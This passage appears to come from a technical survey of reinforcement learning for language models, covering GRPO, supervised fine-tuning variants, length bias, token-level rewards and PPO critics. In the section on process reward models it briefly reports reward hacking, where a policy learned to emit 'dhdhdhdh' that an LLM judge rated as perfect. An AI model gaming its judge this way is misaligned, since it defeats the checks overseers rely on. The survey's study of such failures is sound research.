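where |y| is the length of the response. The first part is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with a weight on each answer. The second part is the same thing with a negative weight, which makes wrong answers less likely. Samineni and colleagues replace the changing weights with +0.5 and −0.5 and call the result filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. "Filtered" refers to the verifier that sorts the answers, and "iterative" to the repeated sampling from the current model. Both this method and their version of GRPO discard groups in which every response is correct or every response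 is wrong.

They tested the method on GSM8K and Countdown, a game in which the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. All the rewards came from an automatic check. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two Qwen-2.5 models solved:

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
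| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Supervised, wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

On GSM8K, the method that uses both kinds of answer scores within 2 points of GRPO. For larger models, it scores 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, and 91.5% against 92.1% with Qwen3-8B.

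These GSM8K results are weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because even training on wrong answers alone does almost as well. Part of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct was built for maths but scored only 0.07% before training, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when they gave it the bare question, but 0.0% with the prompt template from DeepSeek's R1 work.

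Countdown separates the methods better. Training on wrong answers alone scores zero. With the larger model, training on correct answers alone scores 18 points below GRPO, and the combined method scores 5.5 points below it. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error of that 5.5-point difference is about 2 points, and different training runs would add more variation. The combined method comes close to GRPO, but the results don't show that they perform equally well.

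On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two methods were again close on GSM8K (83.5% against 84.6%) and Countdown (54.9% against 56.0%). Samineni and colleagues also tested the GSM8K-trained versions on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. The supervised method scored 49.4%, while GRPO scored 34.0%, which was below the model's 40.8% before training. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the supervised method scored 30.2% and GRPO 33.0%.

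### Whether the supervised method is itself RL

The supervised method gives a correct answer a weight of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, which is the 0-or-1 reward minus 0.5. Apart from its length weights, clipping and filtering, the method is therefore REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.5.

The filtering changes little. For a prompt with success rate p and groups of G responses, discarding the uniform groups multiplies the expected REINFORCE gradient by

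1 − ½ [ p^(G−1) + (1 − p)^(G−1) ]

This factor is between one half and one, so the update for that prompt keeps its direction and shrinks by at most half. GRPO's changing weights do have an advantage over the constant ones. If one response in five is correct, GRPO gives it +2 and the others −0.5 each, which add up to zero. The constant weights of +0.5 and −0.5 add up to −1.5, so they make the model's sampled answers less likely overall, which adds noise on hard prompts.

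The method also differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in two important ways. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every example in a fixed set more likely. Here the model has to generate new examples as it changes, and it also learns from bad examples by making them less likely. Samineni and colleagues acknowledge the first difference in their revised paper, which calls the method an on-policy variant of supervised fine-tuning. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, they had called the standard approach effectively equivalent to "outcome-driven supervised learning". They were criticizing the present formulation, and they insisted in the same abstract that RL in a broader sense could be a great tool for language models.

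Their objection to shared credit is also overstated. They write that GRPO rewards each token equally without considering the return still to come from that point. With a single final reward and no discount, that return equals the final reward at every token. GRPO uses a single sampled outcome instead of a critic's predicted average, so its estimate is noisier, but it still estimates the right quantity. The first assumption is accurate for a single response, but not for agents that use tools, whose state includes text they didn't write.

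Their argument shows that, in these experiments, a developer could do without GRPO's group-based advantages and most of its other components. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the benefit of RLVR comes from sampling the model's own answers and filtering them by outcome, which fits their results. The argument is harder to apply to RLHF, because a reward model's scores don't divide naturally into correct and incorrect, and a threshold would discard the differences within each group. Dropping the KL penalty is also riskier in RLHF. Liu and colleagues drop it for RLVR because a rule-based check remains accurate however much the policy changes, whereas a learned reward model is reliable only near its training data.

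*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the weights of models before and after training. RL and supervised fine-tuning changed the structure of the weights in much the same way. The paper infers that the two methods are effectively equivalent, though it acknowledges earlier work in which RL generalised better. The inference is weak, because two models can show the same broad pattern of changes in their weights and still answer differently.

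### Length bias

Responses often grow longer during RLVR, and DeepSeek interpreted this growth in R1 as the model learning to think for longer. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage and divides by the response's length, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty.

The bias comes from the division by length, not the shared advantage, since REINFORCE also shares the advantage but doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO, which keeps the shared advantage but removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with a 0-or-1 reward. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO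 limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the correction mainly saved tokens.

Some growth remained after the correction, so the bias can't be the only reason responses get longer. Samineni and colleagues found that most of the growth on Countdown came from wrong answers, which first got shorter and then much longer, while correct answers changed little in length. The bias would produce that pattern, but so could a change in which problems the model gets wrong. As it improves, the problems it still fails are the harder ones, and it may write more on those. Training on correct answers alone produced no such growth, which supports the bias explanation, but that model also solved fewer problems, so its failures came from a different mix of problems.

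The same problem appears in PPO code. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's definition doesn't include this division. Two of them, TRL and OpenRLHF, are common tools for RLHF, where long responses with below-average scores would benefit in the same way. Liu and colleagues suspect the habit comes from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length sequences and dividing by that length is harmless.

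*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones. To check whether the bias affected its conclusions about accuracy, it repeated the comparison with the corrected version of GRPO, and the performance trends stayed the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, still recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without becoming more accurate, or when the easiest prompts dominate the updates. The second problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when almost all responses to a prompt succeed or almost all fail.

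### Spreading the reward over tokens

If late rewards make learning slow, an obvious remedy is to give some of the reward earlier. One way is to collect new information, such as a person's grade for each step. Another is to split the reward model's existing score across the response. Splitting the score is cheaper, but it can help only to a limited extent.

Suppose a developer splits the final score R into token rewards r_1, …, r_T that add up to R, and each r_t depends only on the text up to token t. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy chooses token t, so they act as a baseline. Splitting the score therefore changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. If r_t also depends on later text, the expected gradient may change.

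*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) splits the score using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the network draws on each token in computing it. Tokens with more attention get a larger share. This takes almost no extra computation, but the shares can depend on the whole response. For example, two responses might have the same opening and different endings. The better one scores 1.0, with 10% of the attention on its ending, and the worse one scores 0.5, with 90% on its ending. The endings then earn 0.1 and 0.45, so an algorithm that credits tokens with the rewards still to come will favour the worse ending. The example is extreme, but it shows that a split can steer training the wrong way even when the shares add up to the right total.

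*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes SCAR, a method that uses Shapley values from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to a joint payoff, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose the first half of a response would score 0.2 alone, the second half 0.4 alone, and the two together 1.0. The first half adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4, and the second half gets 0.6. An exact calculation for 20 pieces of text would need scores for about a million combinations, so SCAR has to approximate. The reward model also has to score fragments that look unlike the finished responses it was trained on.

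Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, take their token rewards from a model trained with DPO. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a policy π_dpo on preference pairs. It then runs PPO with a reward for each token of

β₁ log( π_dpo(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ) − β₂ log( π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) )

The first term rewards tokens that DPO made more likely, and the second is the usual KL penalty. A small reward model adds a score at the last token, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short. Each token's reward depends only on the text so far, so this method avoids the problem with the attention weights.

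Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on preference data and measured how often judges preferred its answers on two chat benchmarks, with corrections for length or style. In the 2025 revision of the paper, the scores were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |

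RTO also reached PPO's level with an eighth of the data. These are substantial gains for RLHF, but the two methods differed in more than the timing of the reward. PPO optimised the score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO optimised a combination of DPO's token rewards and the score of a 1-billion-parameter model. RTO might therefore have gained from a better reward instead of an earlier one. SimPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without RL, came within 2 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 but was well behind it on Arena-Hard.

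They also give a theoretical argument for token rewards. Let A be the size of the vocabulary and H the length of the response, and assume that an expert model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), where ξ + 1 is below H. A learner that receives only total scores may need A^H attempts to find the best response, while one that receives a reward for every token needs at most A^(ξ+1). With two possible tokens, ten positions and ξ = 3, that is 16 attempts instead of 1,024. But the token rewards in this theorem are the expert's log-probabilities, which contain real information about each step. A reward learned from comparisons of whole responses can only estimate that information, and the estimate may be wrong.

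### Rewarding each step

A process reward model grades each step of a solution, with or without also grading the final answer. A correct first step can earn credit even if the solution later fails, so this provides information that a final check doesn't and can help with both kinds of sparsity. Patel asked Karpathy why, given such obvious advantages, process reward models hadn't been more successful.

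Karpathy answered that a program can easily compare a final answer with the correct one, but nobody has a simple rule for how much credit a partial solution deserves. Laboratories therefore use a language model to judge partial solutions, and the policy learns to exploit the judge. He recalled a run on maths problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to the maximum. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as perfect. He estimated that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

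This is the same over-optimisation that limits reward models in RLHF. A developer who replaces a reliable final check with a learned judge gets earlier feedback, but the policy can then exploit the judge's errors. This matters less in RLHF, where the final score is already learned. Karpathy's figures are a rough guess from experience, and some attempts have gone better. Zhong and colleagues report that later work, including a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues called process reinforcement through implicit rewards, used DPO-style token rewards to improve reasoning as well as chat.

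Finer-grained credit assignment has more support in tasks with several turns, where methods such as GiGPO don't need a judge for each step. Karpathy hopes models will review their solutions more as people do and learn from what they find. By October 2025 he had seen papers on the idea, but none that convincingly showed it working at the scale of a leading laboratory.

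## Whether a value function is needed

Classical RL usually handles late rewards with a value function, which in PPO means training a second network, the critic. Most language model developers now don't use a critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all current methods assign credit from complete outcomes, not from predictions made along the way.

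### What the critic does in PPO

The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns one number instead of next-token probabilities. Given a prefix s_t, it predicts V(s_t), the average reward over all the ways the current policy might finish the response. It learns from the policy's own responses by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and a target, which in the simplest case is the reward the finished response received.

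PPO then measures how the prediction changes from one token to the next. With no discount, the change is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where V is zero once the response has ended. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from token t onwards, with less weight on later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, a token's advantage is just the change in prediction that followed it. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave A_t = R − V(s_t), the final reward minus a baseline. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.5 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. The tokens get these advantages:

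| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.27 | +0.60 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.60 |

A low λ usually reduces noise, because an early token's advantage depends less on what happened later in one particular response. But it also introduces bias whenever the critic is wrong. Suppose the true value after the second token is 0.9 instead of 0.4. At λ = 0, the second token gets −0.3 when it should get +0.2, and more data won't help as long as the critic keeps making the same mistake. At λ = 1, the second token gets +0.3 whatever the critic predicts for the next prefix. The third token's credit is still too high, but that error comes from its own baseline, so it cancels on average. Using the critic's later predictions in place of real outcomes is called bootstrapping.

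Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive a bound on PPO's error. For a response of T tokens with no discount, the critic's bias enters the bound through a factor of 1 − λ^(T−1). This factor is zero at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, a common default, it is 0.95 for a response of 60 tokens, so only 5% of the weight in the first token's advantage falls on the actual reward and the rest falls on the critic's predictions. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the actual reward has almost no weight.

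PPO's other main component is the clipping rule, which drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage favours.

An RLHF system with PPO can hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. Unlike the reference policy and the reward model, the critic is trained along with the policy, so the optimiser has to store extra numbers for each of its weights. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) put the memory needed for a 7-billion-parameter model's critic at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter.

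### Two doors into one room

Suppose a maze has two doors, A and B, that open into the same room, and an agent in that room finds the exit half the time. The agent has escaped 8 of the 10 times it used door A and 42 of the 90 times it used door B. If it estimates each door's value only from the times it used that door, it will value A at 0.8 and B at about 0.47, so it would come to prefer A even though the doors are equally good.

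A critic can give the room itself a value. It averages all 100 visits, 50 of them successful, and uses the result, 0.5, as the estimate for both doors. The standard error for door A drops from 0.16 to 0.05 without any extra attempts. This works because the agent's chance of success from the room doesn't depend on which door it used. Much of the classical case for critics relies on such shared states, which are common in mazes, board games and simulated robots.

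Each prefix of a text has exactly one history, so two responses never share a state after they diverge. Two solutions to an algebra problem might both reach "so the numbers are 3 and 8", but if one called the smaller number x and the other called the larger number x, their prefixes are still different. A table with one entry per prefix would hold a single outcome in nearly every entry. For a successful response, it would record a 1 at every position, which doesn't show which step mattered.

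A neural critic can help only if it learns to assign similar values to both prefixes because they contain the right numbers, which is harder than learning to recognise a room. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that classical states are often compact summaries of what matters for the future, whereas a text prefix contains everything written so far. The critic has to learn which parts matter, and an early slip that looks harmless may ruin the answer 2,000 tokens later.

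### Averaging several responses to one prompt

One state does come up repeatedly: the prompt. A developer can sample several responses to it and average their rewards, which estimates the prompt's value without any critic. Estimating a value by averaging sampled outcomes is known as a Monte Carlo method. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples k responses and compares each with the average of the others:

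A_i = R_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient stays unbiased. GRPO includes it and then divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, RLOO gives the successful response +1 and each failure −0.33. GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. Within a group, the two methods' values differ only by a constant factor, since R_i minus the average of the others equals k/(k−1) times R_i − R̄. The methods differ in how much weight they give one prompt relative to another, because GRPO divides by σ, which varies between prompts.

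Neither method estimates a value for any prefix after the prompt.

### The case against PPO in RLHF

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) made the best-known argument that RLHF doesn't need PPO in *Back to Basics*. They argued that PPO was designed to control large, noisy updates in policies that start from random weights, and that a fine-tuned language model rarely produces such updates. In their measurements, the model gave about 60% of the probability at each step after the first to the most likely token, and more than 90% to the top 16.

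Probability is concentrated on a few tokens at each step, but sampled responses still vary. If each token independently had a 60% chance of being the most likely one, a 60-token response would consist entirely of most likely tokens about once in 20 trillion attempts. If the gradient has little noise, this is more likely because different responses to a prompt earn similar rewards.

Researchers tested the argument on two datasets, using reward models trained on human preferences. TL;DR contains forum posts to summarise, and Anthropic-HH contains conversations that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. The language models were Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, both from 2023, so the results are dated, but they influenced what developers did next.

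"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) varied λ in PPO while training Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. The reward was highest at λ = 1, which involves no bootstrapping, and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The bias from bootstrapping therefore outweighed the benefit of lower noise. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward, if anything. The policy took only two gradient steps on each batch, so it had little opportunity to drift from the policy that generated the responses.

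The main comparison included RAFT, which samples k responses, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or probability ratios. It still trains a critic, but uses it only as a baseline. REINFORCE instead subtracts a running average of all the rewards seen in training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference answer from the dataset:

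| Method | Use of a critic | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | None | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | None | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

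RLOO beat PPO by 10 points on TL;DR and by 32 points on HH with Llama. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF and that modelling partial responses is unnecessary.

The 32-point gap may reflect a badly tuned PPO rather than PPO in general. With Llama on HH, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that PPO had partly collapsed. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied only, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model added a cause and some advice. GPT-4 chose the more helpful response, and a single sentence will often lose that comparison. Zhong and colleagues later got PPO to beat DPO on two chat benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, although their setup was different.

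The learning rate probably wasn't the problem. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but ended up using the same rate for every method. They acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4's verdicts against human preferences.

RLOO also benefits from generating several responses to each prompt, an advantage that has little to do with critics. On TL;DR, its win rate was 74.2% with two responses and 77.9% with four. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that the extra sampling takes time.

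Comparing REINFORCE with the vanilla policy gradient is a cleaner test of whether a value function helps, because their expected gradients are the same and the practical difference is the baseline. REINFORCE subtracts a running average of rewards, while the vanilla policy gradient subtracts a separate prediction for every prefix, made by a critic the size of the policy. On TL;DR, REINFORCE scored 70.7% and the vanilla policy gradient 70.4%. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the critic showed no measurable advantage over the running average.

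That near-tie supports a narrower conclusion than the one in *Back to Basics*. Neither treating tokens as separate actions nor having a critic measurably hurt performance on TL;DR. PPO did worse when it also bootstrapped from the critic's predictions, which agrees with the experiment on λ.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

RLVR on hard maths problems seemed to show conclusively that a critic was unnecessary. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on contest problems with an automatic check of the final answer. At first they followed two practices from RLHF, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic from a reward model's weights. Accuracy fell soon after training began, and the model's long chains of reasoning became shorter.

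They traced the shrinking to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so it tends to score incomplete text low and raise the score as the text nears completion. A critic with those weights therefore predicts steady improvement even when the response isn't getting better. If its prediction rises by 0.01 with each token, GAE with λ = 0.95 adds about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but much less to one near the end. Training then favours the early tokens, and responses get shorter. PPO's very short answers in *Back to Basics* may have had a similar cause, though nobody has shown this.

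The other habit, setting λ to 0.95, left the critic with too little information. At that setting, the critic's training targets also consist almost entirely of its own later predictions, and the final reward shrinks to almost nothing long before it reaches the start of a long response. Yuan and colleagues explain that λ = 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and the total is very noisy. A single score at the end of a response doesn't have that problem.

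VC-PPO, a repaired version of PPO, makes two changes. It first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy until the critic's predictions are reasonable. It then uses separate values of λ, 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 or 0.99 for the policy's advantages. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO solved 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one.

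Once the critic was working, some bootstrapping helped. Yuan and colleagues kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied only the policy's:

| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite, that λ = 1 gave the best results. The two experiments differ in response length, reward and critic quality. A longer response leaves more room for noise, and a better critic adds less bias, so both favour some bootstrapping. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Yuan and colleagues report one score for each setting, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

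A fixed λ still has an awkward property. At 0.99, the actual reward has a weight of 37% in the advantage of a token 100 places from the end, but only 0.004% at 1,000 places. VAPO, a later method from the same laboratory, adjusts λ to the length T of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αT)

With α = 0.5, λ is 0.98 for a 100-token response and 0.9998 for a 10,000-token one. The weight of the actual reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/α), or 14%, regardless of response length. *VAPO* reported strong results against methods without a critic, but *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes it as combining this rule with several earlier refinements, so we can't tell from its results how much the critic contributed.

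### Accurate values without a critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critics estimate value accurately. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B with an automatic check on two sets of maths problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH. Both models are again from before 2025. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted the successes.

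For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time. When ranking five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised the openings, which resemble its training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

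Their own method, VinePPO, removes the network and keeps the value function. At the start of each reasoning step, the program returns to that prefix and the policy writes nine alternative endings, whose average reward serves as the value:

V(s) ≈ (1/K) Σ R(ending k), with K = 9

A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If four of nine endings succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of 0.44. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, and 70% to 90% of them came within 0.05 of the true value.

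VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. The extra endings made each training iteration take up to twice as long for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, 1.5 times faster for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller. Since VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, this is good evidence that accurate values help and that PPO's critic wasn't producing them.

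However, repeated sampling takes much more computation as responses grow. With nine endings from each of ten evenly spaced steps, the model writes about 50 times as many tokens as the response contains, and with a hundred steps, about 450 times as many. A critic needs only one pass through the text, so a good one would save the most computation on long responses.

### Flat predictions

PPO's critics in the VinePPO experiments had looked healthy by the usual measure. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for:

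1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than a constant scores 0. If the score is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction makes the advantages noisier than subtracting the average reward would. *EVPO* (2026), a paper on RLVR, shows that the sign of this score reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. The VinePPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, yet they could barely rank possible next steps.

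A critic can have a high explained variance without learning anything about individual steps, because most of the variation in rewards can come from differences between problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 throughout every response to an easy problem and 0.05 throughout every response to a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81. GRPO gets roughly the same information without a second network by averaging the rewards of a few responses to each problem.

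Li and colleagues found something close to this in PPO runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, again with an automatic check. They estimated the true value at points along each response, using at least 128 continuations for each point. Those values often jumped sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly level. The critic learned to separate successful responses from failures but got worse at tracking changes within a response. The researchers call this value flattening.

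They also reproduced the flattening in FrozenLake, a classic exercise in which an agent crosses a grid without falling through holes. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. So flattening is not unique to text, though text has vastly more states than these grids.

Part of their explanation is a piece of algebra. When every prefix of a response has the same target R, the critic's average loss on that response splits into two terms:

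(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

Here v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The second term penalises any variation in the predictions within a response, including variation that is correct. This penalty wouldn't matter if the critic were trained on many different endings for each prefix, because the best prediction would still be the true average return for that prefix. But the critic is normally trained on only one ending per prefix, so the lack of shared states is a problem here too.

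Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and adds a fourth near the end of long responses. The rest of PPO stays the same. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| SP³O | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Plain PPO and GRPO have similar scores, as expected if an ordinary critic mainly learns how hard each problem is. SP³O scores higher than both, by a lot on the smaller model and by at least 2 points on the larger.

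The explanation for its success is less certain than the scores. Choosing the three points at random gave 36.6% on the smaller model, slightly worse than plain PPO, even though three random points reduce the penalty on variation just as much. Li and colleagues suggest that random points can fall too close together and so produce nearly identical updates. That may be part of the reason, but the effect seems too small to explain the whole gap of 9 percentage points.

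### The same comparison at many batch sizes

Wei and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons reached different conclusions partly because each used only one batch size. They compared PPO and GRPO, using the same policy objective for both, in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them on language models. Automatic checks supplied the rewards in the language model runs.

They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c measures how closely the method's average gradient points in the true direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The noise scale ν measures how much individual estimates scatter around that average. For a batch of B responses, the expected match with the true gradient is approximately

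c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but does not change c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, because its critic is biased but reduces noise, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. Their scores are equal at 1,500 responses, and with 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. In the control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient, this formula closely predicted their results.

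On maths problems, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO.

They also trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that types commands into a terminal, for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods were level at 2,048. GRPO therefore needed a larger batch to catch up on the longer task. But the two tasks differ in much more than length, and the agent results come from one training run per setting.

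Classical control tasks show the effect of episode length more clearly. In Pendulum, where the policy must swing a pendulum upright, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 steps, at 256 when they lasted 25, and only at 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with light bootstrapping still led GRPO at a batch size of 65,536 when episodes lasted 200 steps. These results fit other evidence from standard RL, where, according to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), group averages generally can't replace a critic.

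PPO's performance also depended on how much it bootstrapped. As batches grew, heavily bootstrapped PPO was the first to lose its lead over GRPO, while lightly bootstrapped PPO usually stayed level or ahead. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline, with λ = 1, worked almost exactly as well as light bootstrapping. But Yuan and colleagues saw a large drop at λ = 1 on long reasoning, so the best setting for language models is still unclear.

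For maths, the critics in this study received the reference answer and a worked solution, and for terminal tasks, they received the hidden tests that would grade the agent. The policy received none of this. The technique is legitimate because the extra information only improves the baseline or the value estimates during training, and the finished model doesn't need it. But it makes the critic's task easier than in ordinary PPO, and in RLHF there is no reference answer for a request such as comforting someone before a presentation.

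### When a critic is worth training

Training a language model does not always require a critic, but the reasons people gave for using one are sound. Values for partial responses reduce noise and help assign credit, as VinePPO showed most directly. Whether a learned network should supply them depends on the length of the task, the quality of the network and the number of responses a developer has the budget to generate.

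For short RLHF answers, dropping the critic is a sensible default. A 50-token summary leaves little room for noise to build up, and sampling a second or third response takes little compute. A reward model also gives almost every response a different score, so comparing each response with the group average nearly always provides a signal. *Back to Basics* exaggerates PPO's weakness, but even its fairest comparison showed no benefit from a critic.

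Long tasks with tools are different because each attempt takes a lot of computation. In Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. PPO with batches of 128 performed as well as GRPO with batches of 512 and used about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours versus 342). GRPO had the advantage when the budget was large enough, matching PPO with 18% to 29% less computation at a batch size of 2,048. Turn-level critics may do better still, because different runs can reach the same web page or file.

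Classical RL's default settings misled developers more than its theory did. Developers copied λ = 0.95 from games and robotics, where rewards accumulate, and initialized critics from reward models because both networks output a single number. Both choices caused failures on long responses, which made critics look worse than they had to.

All the repaired critics described here learned from automatic checks. A critic for long RLHF responses would instead have to predict a learned score, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. If the policy finds a flaw in the reward model, an accurate critic would help it locate the tokens that exploit that flaw.

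## How much exploration matters when training starts from a pretrained model

Exploration means trying actions other than the ones that currently look best, to find out what reward they earn. Classical RL agents often need a lot of it because they start with a random policy and can learn only from rewards they happen to reach. Pretrained language models start with a much better policy. Suppose the goal is to make a model produce the film quote "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". A policy that picked each of the 14 words at random from a 100,000-word vocabulary would succeed once in 10^70 attempts. When Clay and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses from the pretrained model Qwen2-7B, 3.5% contained the quote.

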